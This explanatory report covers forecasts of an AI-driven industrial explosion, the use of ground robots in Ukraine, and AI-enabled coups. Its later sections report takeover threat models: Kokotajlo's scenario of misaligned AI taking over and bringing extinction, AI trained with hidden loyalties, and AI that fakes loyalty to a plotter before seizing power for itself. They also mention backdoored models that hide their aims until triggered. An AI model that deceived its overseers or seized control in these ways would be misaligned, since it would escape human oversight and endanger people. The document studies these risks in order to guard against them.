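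The starting number and the target are both rough estimates. Most of the 5 million robots are single-purpose arms that could not build one another, so the starting number should be much lower. The target may be too high, because a robot that works day and night can replace about four people, and a hostile AI would not need to staff restaurants or schools. But a target ten times smaller would require only 3.3 fewer doublings, and the doubling time matters more.

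### Three stages of an industrial explosion

An industrial explosion is runaway growth in physical production that occurs once automated factories and robots build more of themselves. Davidson and Hadshar, who call their work a rough research note, expect it to begin after AI has overtaken people at mental work. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI model almost at once, but it would need years to produce millions of robots, even with a perfect design. Davidson and Hadshar divide the explosion into three stages.

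In the first, AI directs human workers. A builder might wear a phone whose camera lets the AI see the job and explain each step. This requires no new robots, so it could start early. Davidson and Hadshar multiply three gains:

- AI coaching could make the average worker about twice as productive, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average.
- Better planning could make firms about three times as productive, which is roughly the lead that top firms have over the average.
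- Office workers who have lost their jobs to AI could move to manual work and double the number of manual workers.

The product is 12, which they round down to about 10. The last factor looks too high for the world as a whole, because manual workers already far outnumber office workers. Without that factor, the gain would be sixfold.

In the second stage, robots do the physical work, including making robots. One factory might make motors and another the machine tools that cut the gears. Together the factories would produce everything they needed, though no single robot would copy itself. Many of the robots might be humanoids at first, because today's equipment suits human bodies. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would initially double about once a year.

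The third stage is nanotechnology, in which extremely small machines would build things from tiny parts. Nobody knows how to build such machines, but small things can generally copy themselves faster than large ones. In good conditions, a fruit fly population can double in days and a rat population in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar think the number of machines might eventually double in days or weeks. The animals show that something with a brain can multiply that fast. But a fruit fly finds its food ready-made and produces only more flies, whereas these machines would also have to make steel and computer chips.

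### Where the yearly doubling comes from

Davidson and Hadshar derive the one-year figure in two ways. Both assume today's physical technology and abundant AI that can control robots as skillfully as people control their own bodies.

Their preferred method asks how long factories take to produce as much as they are worth:

doubling time = value of buildings and equipment ÷ value produced per year

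American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. At that rate, they would take about two years to produce as much value as their buildings and equipment are worth. This calculation leaves out the cost of labour, but Davidson and Hadshar think running factories day and night would more than make up for that. Better management by AI might then cut the time by a factor of two to four. Their final estimate is a year or less.

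The second method is to calculate how long a robot takes to earn back its cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Five months is too short for a doubling time, because the price of a robot today includes only a small share of the cost of its factory. Doubling the number of robots every few months would mean building new factories in weeks instead of a year or two. Allowing for that raises the estimate to between one and two years, and replacing expensive human engineers with AI lowers it to about one year.

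The main text puts the initial doubling time at around a year, but the appendix with the calculations puts it at a few years, so the result is not firm. A doubling time of two years has precedent, since solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about that often when demand was high.

Growth could also speed up as manufacturers learn to make robots more cheaply. Davidson and Hadshar found no trustworthy figures for robots, but data from other industries suggest that the number of robots would double one to five times before the growth rate itself doubled. If it took three doublings, the first three would take three years, the next three 18 months and the next three nine months, so 8 billion robots would arrive in about five and a half years instead of 11.

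### Counting the whole supply chain

Davidson and Hadshar's first method considers manufacturing in isolation. But robot factories also need electricity, metal and transport, so the industries that supply these would have to grow too. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funding organisation Coefficient Giving, includes those industries in the series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). Fin Moorhouse interviewed Binder about the series for Forethought's podcast in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026).

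Binder uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what every industry buys from every other. A toy economy with 100 machines shows the principle. Each machine can spend a year either making 10 tonnes of steel or building two more machines, and each new machine takes 5 tonnes of steel.

- If 50 machines make steel, they produce 500 tonnes. The other 50 use all of it to build 100 machines, so the total doubles in a year.
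- If only 20 machines make steel, they produce 200 tonnes. That is enough for 40 new machines, however many builders are waiting.
- If poorer ore halves what each steelmaking machine can produce, the best plan is to put two-thirds of the machines on steel. They then supply enough for about 67 new machines.

The economy therefore grows fastest with the right mix of industries, and a problem in one industry slows growth by less than one might expect, because the others can shift resources towards it. The real calculation covers 398 industries, plus robots and computing, and solves the equation

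*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

Here *x* lists the yearly output of each industry. *Ax* is the material the industries use up, *Dx* replaces worn-out equipment, and *gKx* is the new equipment and buildings they need to grow at rate *g*. The largest possible *g* gives the shortest doubling time, 0.69/*g*. The method assumes that the economy reinvests everything and that AI and robots do all the work.

Binder starts with free labour and adds costs one at a time. He assumes that a robot body costs $30,000. The two columns show doubling times for factories that run around the clock with normal stops for maintenance, and for factories that never stop:

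| Costs included | With normal stops | Without stops |
|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.8 years | 0.5 years |
| Robots and computing | 0.9 years | 0.6 years |
| Costlier mining and energy | 1.0 years | 0.6 years |
| Construction and delivery delays | 1.2 years | 0.7 years |
| Goods that people consume | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |

Consumption affects the doubling time most, and it depends more on politics than on engineering. The price of robots matters much less. With factories used as they are today, making robots and computing ten times as expensive would lengthen the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1.

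Binder's agreement with Davidson and Hadshar is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies would be. Binder was one of the people who suggested their preferred method, Davidson commented on Binder's work, and both estimates use American industrial data. But Binder also ran a simpler version of the calculation for other rich countries, which gave 1.4 years for Japan and 1.8 for Germany.

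Yearly doubling would also take time to begin, because today's economy makes too many consumer goods and too few machine tools to copy itself quickly. In the second part of the series, Binder estimates that energy production would take about four years to double after full automation and roughly two more to double again. The number of robots would rise faster, from almost none to tens of millions within a few years.

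The third part covers ways to speed up growth with known industrial methods. Factories without people need no offices, canteens or payroll departments. In an economy that doubles every year, building a machine to last 30 years is also wasteful, because for almost all of that time it would be a tiny part of a much larger economy. Cheaper machines that wear out sooner would allow faster growth. So would some older methods that used more labour and less equipment, such as those of a 1947 steel mill. Together these changes might shorten the doubling time to between four and eight months.

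### What could slow it down

Every power station takes energy to build, and no economy can double faster than its energy supply, a limit that cleverness alone can't remove. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, it needs ten days to replace the energy used to make it. Today's large solar installations take about a year. In the fourth part, Binder finds that an economy running on them would double in about 1.4 years, compared with seven months on fossil fuels.

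Binder replies that manufacturers build today's solar panels to last 25 years. A thinner system designed to last one year could generate as much energy as it took to make in about ten days, even with batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines. If factories and delays are included, energy production could take between ten days and a month to double. But this system is only a design, and its solar cells use a technology that nobody yet produces on a large scale. Binder also concedes that complex products such as robots and chips may be harder to multiply than power.

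The raw materials for the robots themselves look like a smaller obstacle. Tesla's Optimus humanoid weighs about 57 kilograms, so 8 billion of them would weigh around 450 million tonnes, while the world mines 2.5 billion tonnes of iron ore every year. The factories, power lines and mines behind the robots would need far more material, and copper is the main worry. The average copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and about 0.5% today.

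In Binder's model, even if mining copper and similar metals took 20 times as much equipment, the economy's growth rate would fall only from 79% to 75% a year, because this mining is such a small part of the economy. Aluminium can also replace copper in most wiring. These arguments are convincing for the first few doublings of the economy. But once the economy had grown tenfold, copper ore would contain only about 0.15% copper. Below roughly 0.1%, the copper is bound within the minerals of ordinary rock, and extracting it may take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

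Permits are harder to model. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years, and Binder's fastest estimates assume that AI removes all regulatory delays. Delay alone would not change the result much. If new buildings stood idle for an average of two years before use, the doubling time would rise from 0.9 years to 1.4. Forethought therefore summarises his result as roughly yearly doubling even with heavy regulation.

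Governments can also refuse permission altogether, but rivalry would make that as hard to sustain as a ban on humanoids. Binder argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that some country would always grant permission, but this does not show that any would grant it quickly. Rivalry can also slow the spread of robots. In July 2026 the United States banned imports of some Chinese humanoids, four-legged robots and their parts on security grounds, according to An ninh Thủ đô's *Trung Quốc chiếm hơn 97% lượng robot hình người xuất xưởng*.

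Another objection is that new technology requires experiments, and intelligence can't speed up all of them. Testing whether a bearing lasts five years may take years. Binder points out that his calculation needs no new research, because it uses production methods from 2017. But it assumes that engineers have already developed robots that can do any physical job. The need for experiments is therefore a weak objection to yearly doubling once such robots exist, but a strong one to any forecast of when doubling will begin. It also counts against nanotechnology, which would require a great deal of research.

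### The last jobs that need people

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviews the arguments for and against very fast growth, and lists tasks that resist automation among the main reasons to doubt it. If robots could do everything except repair the machines that make advanced chips, the number of people with that skill might limit the whole economy.

Binder replies that people displaced by robots elsewhere could do the missing work. If one task in 20 still needed people, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, and AI might learn the remaining tasks by then. The reply works for simple jobs such as sorting parts, but less well for repairing chip-making machines, which a warehouse worker can't learn to do in a few weeks, although AI coaching might help.

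A reader of the first part of the series thought that advanced chips could well be the main bottleneck. Binder doubted it because chips are a small share of the equipment the economy needs, but he said he had not investigated the question in detail.

He is more confident that robots will be able to do manual work. For decades, people have used remotely controlled machines to handle radioactive material and perform surgery, and amputees have farmed and welded with a simple two-part hook. He thinks this shows that skilled work depends more on the mind in control than on the hand. These examples are a useful answer to Rodney Brooks, who thinks robots need something much closer to human touch. But the wearer of a hook can feel some of its grip through the pull of the cable, so the hook example does not show that touch is unnecessary.

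Even a few jobs that still needed people would matter in a takeover. An economy in which people did one task in 20 could grow very quickly, but it would stop if those people refused to work. Lee's argument would fail only if robots could replace people throughout the supply chain, including those with the rarest skills. Growth could therefore become explosive years before machines could do without people.

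Another reader of the series questioned whether there would be demand for so much production, asking who would buy a car every other day. One answer was that factories on an alien planet could keep growing without selling anything to the local animals, but that assumes people have lost control. If people keep control, an arms race is a more plausible reason for growth to continue long after consumers have had enough. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview on the Effective Altruism Forum made the broader criticism that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is.

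### Kokotajlo's robot economy

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and the lead author of *AI 2027*, thinks it is likely. He described how it might happen in a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, recorded in September 2025:

1. A company builds a superintelligence, which is limited at first by its inability to act in the physical world.
2. The company buys car factories or forms partnerships with their owners, and converts them to make robots. Cars and robots use similar parts.
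3. It also pays millions of people to build factories in special economic zones. The AI watches unskilled workers through their phones and tells them where each part goes.
4. The new robots work in mines, on building sites and in factories, where they make more robots and more factories.
5. AI systems that no longer need people take over. Kokotajlo expects human extinction to follow by default, because the AI could pursue its goals better without people and not because it hated them.

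He thinks that a robot economy could emerge within months and might eventually double every few weeks, or even every few hours. As evidence, he cites grass, which doubles in weeks, and algae, which double in hours. Binder rejects the comparison with algae because they can't generate electricity or send energy over long distances.

Binder assumes an AI that matches human workers and uses known production methods, while Kokotajlo assumes one that is far more intelligent than people and improves the methods as it goes. A superintelligence might well beat Binder's four to eight months, but some steps would be hard to speed up. For example, concrete needs time to set, and a new chip factory needs many production runs before most of its chips work.

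A robot economy would remove one reason for AI to keep people alive, but that would be dangerous only if the AI was misaligned or its owners wanted to get rid of other people. Kokotajlo expects misalignment because nobody yet knows how to give such systems reliable goals. He still puts the chance of a good outcome at about 25% to 30%, and wants countries to agree on limits that inspectors can verify by tracking computer chips.

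### What companies are building now

Tesla has already done on a small scale what Kokotajlo describes. It stopped making two of its car models in early May 2026, converted their production line in Fremont, California, and announced about five months later, in October, that the line had begun to make Optimus robots. The company calls this the hardest increase in production in its history, because no supply chain for humanoid robots existed. Tesla has yet to show that it can make the robots in large numbers, and Infobae's *Tesla inició la producción de su robot Optimus* (2026) reports that it has not disclosed how many it has made.

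Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wants to make 20,000 robots a week by the end of 2027, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production, Musk Eyes 20,000 Units A Week* (2026). That is just over a million a year. Smart Analytics Global forecasts about 60,000 humanoids worldwide in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030, An ninh Thủ đô reports. Musk's target would have Tesla alone producing at twice the rate forecast for the entire world in 2030.

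Other American targets are lower. Figure has designed its factory for 12,000 robots a year and Boston Dynamics plans 30,000, according to International Business Times' *The Top 10 Best Humanoid Robot Manufacturers in 2026*. Chinese companies have built many more robots. AgiBot made its second 5,000 in three months, reaching a total of 10,000 by late March. Unitree had made about 18,000 two-legged humanoids by August, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date* (2026).

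Morgan Stanley raised its 2026 forecast for China from 28,000 humanoid robots to 50,000, as Liao (2026) reports in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*.

If Smart Analytics Global is right, yearly shipments will double about every 16 months until 2030. This is close to the pace in Binder's model, but here the growth comes from investors paying people to build factories for a product that barely existed a few years ago, and fast growth is easier from a small base. At a million robots a year, making one for each of the world's 8 billion people would take 8,000 years.

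Tesla is sending its first production robots to an internal programme called Optimus Academy, where they will collect training data before starting work in the company's factories. Until robots can do most of the work of making more robots, their numbers will grow only as fast as people can build and staff the factories that make them.

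## Robots in war and the need for human soldiers

Machines already use force against people in war. In Ukraine, robots have blown up bunkers, fired heavy machine guns at soldiers and taken prisoners. People steered them remotely in the best-documented attacks. If robots could fight without people steering them, a ruler or someone plotting to seize power might no longer need thousands of soldiers willing to obey.

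Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further approval once a person has activated it. That person may not know exactly what it will hit, when, or where. Even an advanced drone is not autonomous in this sense if its pilot chooses the target. Autonomous weapons do not have to use AI. Some warships carry guns that use radar and fairly simple rules to fire automatically at incoming missiles.

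### Ground robots in Ukraine

Ukrainian forces carried out 7,511 missions with ground robots in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to NV's *Ветер больших перемен* (2026). Most ground robots carry supplies or evacuate the wounded. Deccan Herald's *Killer robots* is probably wrong to attribute more than 9,000 missions in March to armed robots, because the number fits the trend for missions of every kind.

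Attacks with robots are rarer but no longer exceptional. The Straits Times' *Ukraine launches 100 attacks with robots on front, military unit tells AFP* reports that one company of Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade had carried out more than 100 by mid-April.

The best-known case took place in the Kharkiv region in the summer of 2025. Ukrainian infantry had attacked a Russian position twice and failed, with loss of life. Their brigade then sent four small remotely controlled vehicles, each carrying 30 kilograms of explosives, while an aerial drone dropped a bomb to clear the way. The first vehicle blew up the entrance to the bunker, and the second stopped outside. The soldiers inside held up a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender, and two of them walked to the Ukrainian lines.

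A junior lieutenant, Mykola Zinkevych, commanded the attack and people drove the vehicles, although Deccan Herald calls it automated. People also decided to hold back the second charge, and that decision saved the men in the bunker. Ukraine has a reason to publicise such successes, since it hopes to sell its robots abroad or trade them for weapons.

In July 2026 another unit used ground robots with 12.7-millimetre machine guns, while aerial drones scouted for them and corrected their fire. Antena 3's *Imagini în premieră* relays the account of the unit's drone commander. Russian soldiers reported over the radio that a machine gun was firing at them, apparently without realising it was on a robot. One man took cover in a building, where an aerial drone hit him. All the ground robots returned. Outsiders can't easily tell how much software contributes to the aiming in such an attack, and Anews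 warns that public information often does not show how far people were involved in a particular strike.

The largest reported attack is also the least certain. Russian sources say that 28 ground robots advanced near Lyman, in eastern Ukraine, on 28 October 2026. According to the Russian account in Defence24's *28 robots for an assault?* (2026), 18 carried two disposable grenade launchers each, two had automatic grenade launchers, and eight carried explosives. The Russians say they spotted the robots and stopped them with explosive drones and air-dropped bombs. Ukraine's command had not confirmed the action by 6 November.

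A Ukrainian analyst writing in NV disputes the Russian account. The verified footage does not show the destruction of all 28 robots. The attack also supposedly drew in Russian reinforcements from nearby, which let Ukrainian troops take positions on one flank. If so, the robots were useful even though they failed to break through. But both sides had an interest in claiming success, and the evidence is not enough to tell who was right.

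### What the fighting shows about machines

All of these were fights between people who used machines. The Russians in the bunker surrendered to an enemy army, and if they had refused, that army's soldiers would have decided what to do next. The attacks are therefore weak evidence about what an AI would do if it had its own weapons.

They are better evidence about the bodies an AI would need. A cart with a camera and a bomb succeeded where infantry had failed twice, without legs, fingers or any sense of touch. Rodney Brooks's doubts about dexterity don't apply to a machine that only has to reach a doorway and explode. Because "robots don't bleed", as Zinkevych put it, commanders can also sacrifice them in ways they would hesitate to sacrifice soldiers.

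Holding ground is much harder for robots. Most ground robots last about 24 hours before their batteries run out or the enemy destroys them, according to Deccan Herald. After robots clear a trench, soldiers have to occupy it or at least change the batteries. Jauns.lv's *Kājnieku vietā kaujā dodas roboti* (2026) reports that in the village of Novoplatonivka, a robot provided covering fire while soldiers searched for the enemy. Brigadier General Andriy Biletsky, whose forces have used ground robots more than any other forces, has repeatedly said that they can't fully replace soldiers.

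Remote control is another weakness. The operator sees the battlefield through a camera close to the ground and usually relies on a second drone for a view from above. Hills and vegetation interrupt the radio link, and the enemy can jam it. 24 Kanal's *Первый в истории штурм с использованием исключительно роботов* says that larger attacks will need connections that resist jamming, such as fibre-optic cable, or more AI on the robot.

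Onboard AI would let a robot continue after losing contact with its operator. The same article describes a tactic in which large drones carry ground robots more than ten kilometres behind enemy lines, where the robots drive themselves to assigned targets. A person still chooses the target, but if the situation changes after contact is lost, the robot must either stop or act without instructions. An army under pressure will want it to keep going. Jamming therefore gives armies a reason to remove the operator, even if nobody wants autonomous weapons for their own sake.

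Robots could soon fight battles mainly against other robots. Robert Tollast, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, called such a battle "a matter of time" in RUSI's *Ukraine calls in 25,000 robots to be front-line ‘cavalry’* (2026). If the Russian account of the Lyman attack is right, something close to this has already happened, with people controlling ground robots on one side and aerial drones on the other.

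### Humanoids on trial

Humanoid robots are far behind. The Next Web reports that in February 2026 Foundation Future Industries, a San Francisco start-up, sent two of its Phantom MK-1 robots to Ukraine. The company described this as the first known deployment of humanoids in a combat theatre. The robots mainly moved supplies in dangerous areas.

Militarnyi's *Ukraine Testing Shows Limited Suitability of Phantom MK-1 Humanoid Robots* (2026) says that the MK-1, which costs about $150,000, is not waterproof, has too little battery life for wide use and can carry only about 20 kilograms. By comparison, one wheeled or tracked robot delivered 300 kilograms of explosives to a Russian shelter in May, according to 24 Kanal. Israel National News' *Trump's son, the IDF and 1,000 robots for Hamas tunnels* recounts a BBC investigation that found the MK-1 on display ran without an internal battery and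 could not get up after a fall.

It is less clear what the robots did with weapons. RBC-Ukraine's *Випробування в Україні допомогли вдосконалити робота Phantom MK2* (2026) describes the trials as non-combat logistics and reconnaissance. But Hiru News' *Could humanoid robots be heading for the battlefield* reports that Foundation's chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, told the BBC that weaponisation was part of the testing in Ukraine. It also reports that the company's American pilot programme allowed the robots to handle weapons but not fire them. The company says a person should make the final decision to use force.

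Foundation Robotics' next model, the MK2, should carry up to 91 kilograms and withstand rain and dust. Humanoid Guide's *Foundation Robotics tests Phantom for military humanoid roles* adds that the company wants to give it wrists that would help it fire weapons. Early production is due to start in 2027, but in late October the company ran short of cash and paid its staff late.

Foundation's forecasts deserve little weight. It once planned to build 10,000 robots by the end of 2026, but by September it had deployed about ten, according to Hindustan Times' *Forget Robot Workers, This Company Wants to Build Soldiers*. The company also says it is discussing selling Israel up to 1,000 robots to search tunnels for traps. Israel has not confirmed this, and Foundation's factory can make 300 to 500 robots a year, so an order of 1,000 would take at least two years to fill.

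The US Army ran a competition for humanoid technology that attracted 103 entries and ended with nine demonstrations in September. Kent lists five winners in *How Robotics Competition Champions are Shaping the Future of Military Tech*. Only one, IHMC Robotics, entered a complete robot, called Alex, that combines AI with human control. Two others won for power systems, one for fingertip sensors and one for command software. The army evidently still wants better batteries and a sense of touch, two of the main things existing humanoids lack. Terrill (2026), in *US Army competition explores military uses for humanoid robots*, likewise considers mass-produced humanoid soldiers a long way off.

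### Why rulers need people who obey

A general who wants to overthrow a government needs soldiers to surround the parliament and officers to pass on orders, and any of them may refuse or warn somebody. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building in Moscow, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed on its third day.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) gives the fullest account of how AI could end rulers' dependence on other people. Today even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers. If AI systems and robots could replace these people and obeyed one person, a very small group could seize power even in an established democracy. The argument depends on AI being better than top human experts at tasks such as planning and hacking, and on robots being able to fully replace soldiers.

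The more people a plot needs, the less likely it is that all of them will join. If it needs ten unit commanders and each independently has an 80% chance of joining, all ten will join only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). Real commanders don't decide independently. Each tries to guess what the others will do, which is why plotters try to look as though they have already won. If one robot accepted an order to take part, others running the same software probably would too, without having to guess what the rest would do.

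Forethought describes four ways to gain control of enough military force, and proposes a rule against each:

| Route | How it works | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed chain of command | The robots put one leader's orders above the law | No single person may control enough military AI for a coup |
| Secret loyalty | A developer trains the AI to obey a hidden master | Armies use AI from several independent developers |
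| Hacking | An attacker takes over some robots and disables others | Defenders use powerful AI to find and repair weaknesses first |
| Secret build-up | Automated factories make a private army | Governments closely supervise weapons development |

Only the last route works without robots already in the army. But it needs something like the automated industry that Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect, so it is probably the most distant. The route through a flawed chain of command needs the least new technology beyond the robots. A president who is commander-in-chief can plausibly insist that military machines obey presidential orders, and during a crisis few people may want to delay deploying the machines by arguing about exceptions.

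The plotters would not need to automate a whole army. Forethought points out that a few battalions, typically a few thousand soldiers at most, have been enough for successful coups when they could keep other forces from intervening. Afterwards, the new ruler could replace even loyal supporters with machines, and strikes would be much less effective if machines could do the strikers' work.

Ukraine's robots have not yet greatly reduced the number of people who must obey orders. They move soldiers from the trenches to control stations, where the soldiers can still refuse an order. Someone plotting to seize power with 1,000 such robots would need hundreds of willing operators, as well as people to charge and repair the machines. The number of people needed falls sharply only when one person can direct many robots at once.

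### When the AI is the plotter

Putting AI in control of an army's weapons would also help a misaligned AI. In Holden Karnofsky's account of a takeover, AI systems must earn money, recruit helpers and find a safe site before they acquire machinery. If they already controlled an army's weapons, they could skip much of this work.

A human plotter might even begin the takeover. Forethought considers a leader who stages a coup with AI that only appears loyal. The coup succeeds at first, but the AI then seizes power for itself. A participant in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong says this could be easy because the leader has to trust the AI with the coup and can't readily use people to control it when the plan was to do without them.

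Some of Forethought's safeguards would help against both dangers. Auditors who look for a secret loyalty to a company's chief executive might also find a goal that nobody intended. Buying AI from several developers makes it less likely that every robot has the same hidden fault. But a rule that robots must obey the law gives much less protection against a misaligned AI, because it works only if training has made the AI follow the rule.

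No army has yet given a general-purpose AI control of its weapons, so the evidence here is indirect. Researchers have trained models to hide their aims until a trigger appears, but Forethought acknowledged in April 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to discover. The argument is about what armies may build, and it would be much weaker if they kept people in charge of each group of robots.

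### What would still stand in the way

Robots don't need food or water, as The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's new warfare 'revolution'* notes, but somebody has to charge them and replace broken parts. This need for human workers protects people better against a long occupation than against a sudden coup. A machine that lasts 24 hours could hold a broadcasting station on the decisive day of a coup, and the technician who charged it the evening before might not know what it was for. Keeping power for years would still depend on workers who could strike, at least until machines could run the whole economy.

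Rival forces are a stronger obstacle. If only a tenth of an army consisted of robots, the remaining soldiers could fight back, and so might the police or another branch of the armed forces. If the 28 robots near Lyman were defeated as the Russians say, defenders with cheap drones can stop a large robotic attack. But the rival forces must be independent, because if most units used software from the same developer, one flaw or hidden instruction could affect them all.

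Engineers could also train robots to refuse orders to attack their own country's parliament, or make them unable to act inside the country unless several officials approve. Soldiers can be bribed or threatened into breaking their oaths, and a well-designed machine might be harder to corrupt.

It is hard to decide when a military robot should refuse an order. In a constitutional crisis, two authorities may both claim to be the lawful government, and a robot may not have enough information to identify the lawful one. Forethought says that today's military AI follows instructions and leaves legal judgement to its operators, and that commanders may not trust it to do anything else. A robot that can overrule its commander could also do so for a bad reason. Requiring several people to approve an order avoids some of these problems by leaving the judgement to people, but it slows the response to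 a real attack. Armies would have to accept that delay before a crisis, because a leader planning a coup would use the crisis to argue for removing it.

### The rules so far

Existing law applies to autonomous weapons. Anyone who uses one must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. But countries have no treaty that specifies which of these weapons are forbidden and how much control people must keep over the rest.

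On 21 November 2026 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that covers weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, agreed in Geneva to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons within two years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will draft it and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Most countries wanted a binding agreement, but the United States and Russia opposed one. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", so the text says "develop" instead.

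Campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) blames years of stalemate on countries that exploited the convention's consensus rule. The same rule could still block a strong text in 2028. A much larger group of 163 states had supported negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee in October, but a treaty without the main military powers would not restrain the armies most likely to build such weapons.

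The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the others. These rules would keep more people involved in the use of force, which would also make a coup harder. But the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, under which states are discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva, covers wars, including civil wars, but not riots and similar internal disturbances. It might not apply if robots surrounded a parliament and nobody fought back.

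In November 2024, US President Biden and Chinese President Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's account of their meeting. The agreement does not cover ground robots, drones or other conventional weapons.
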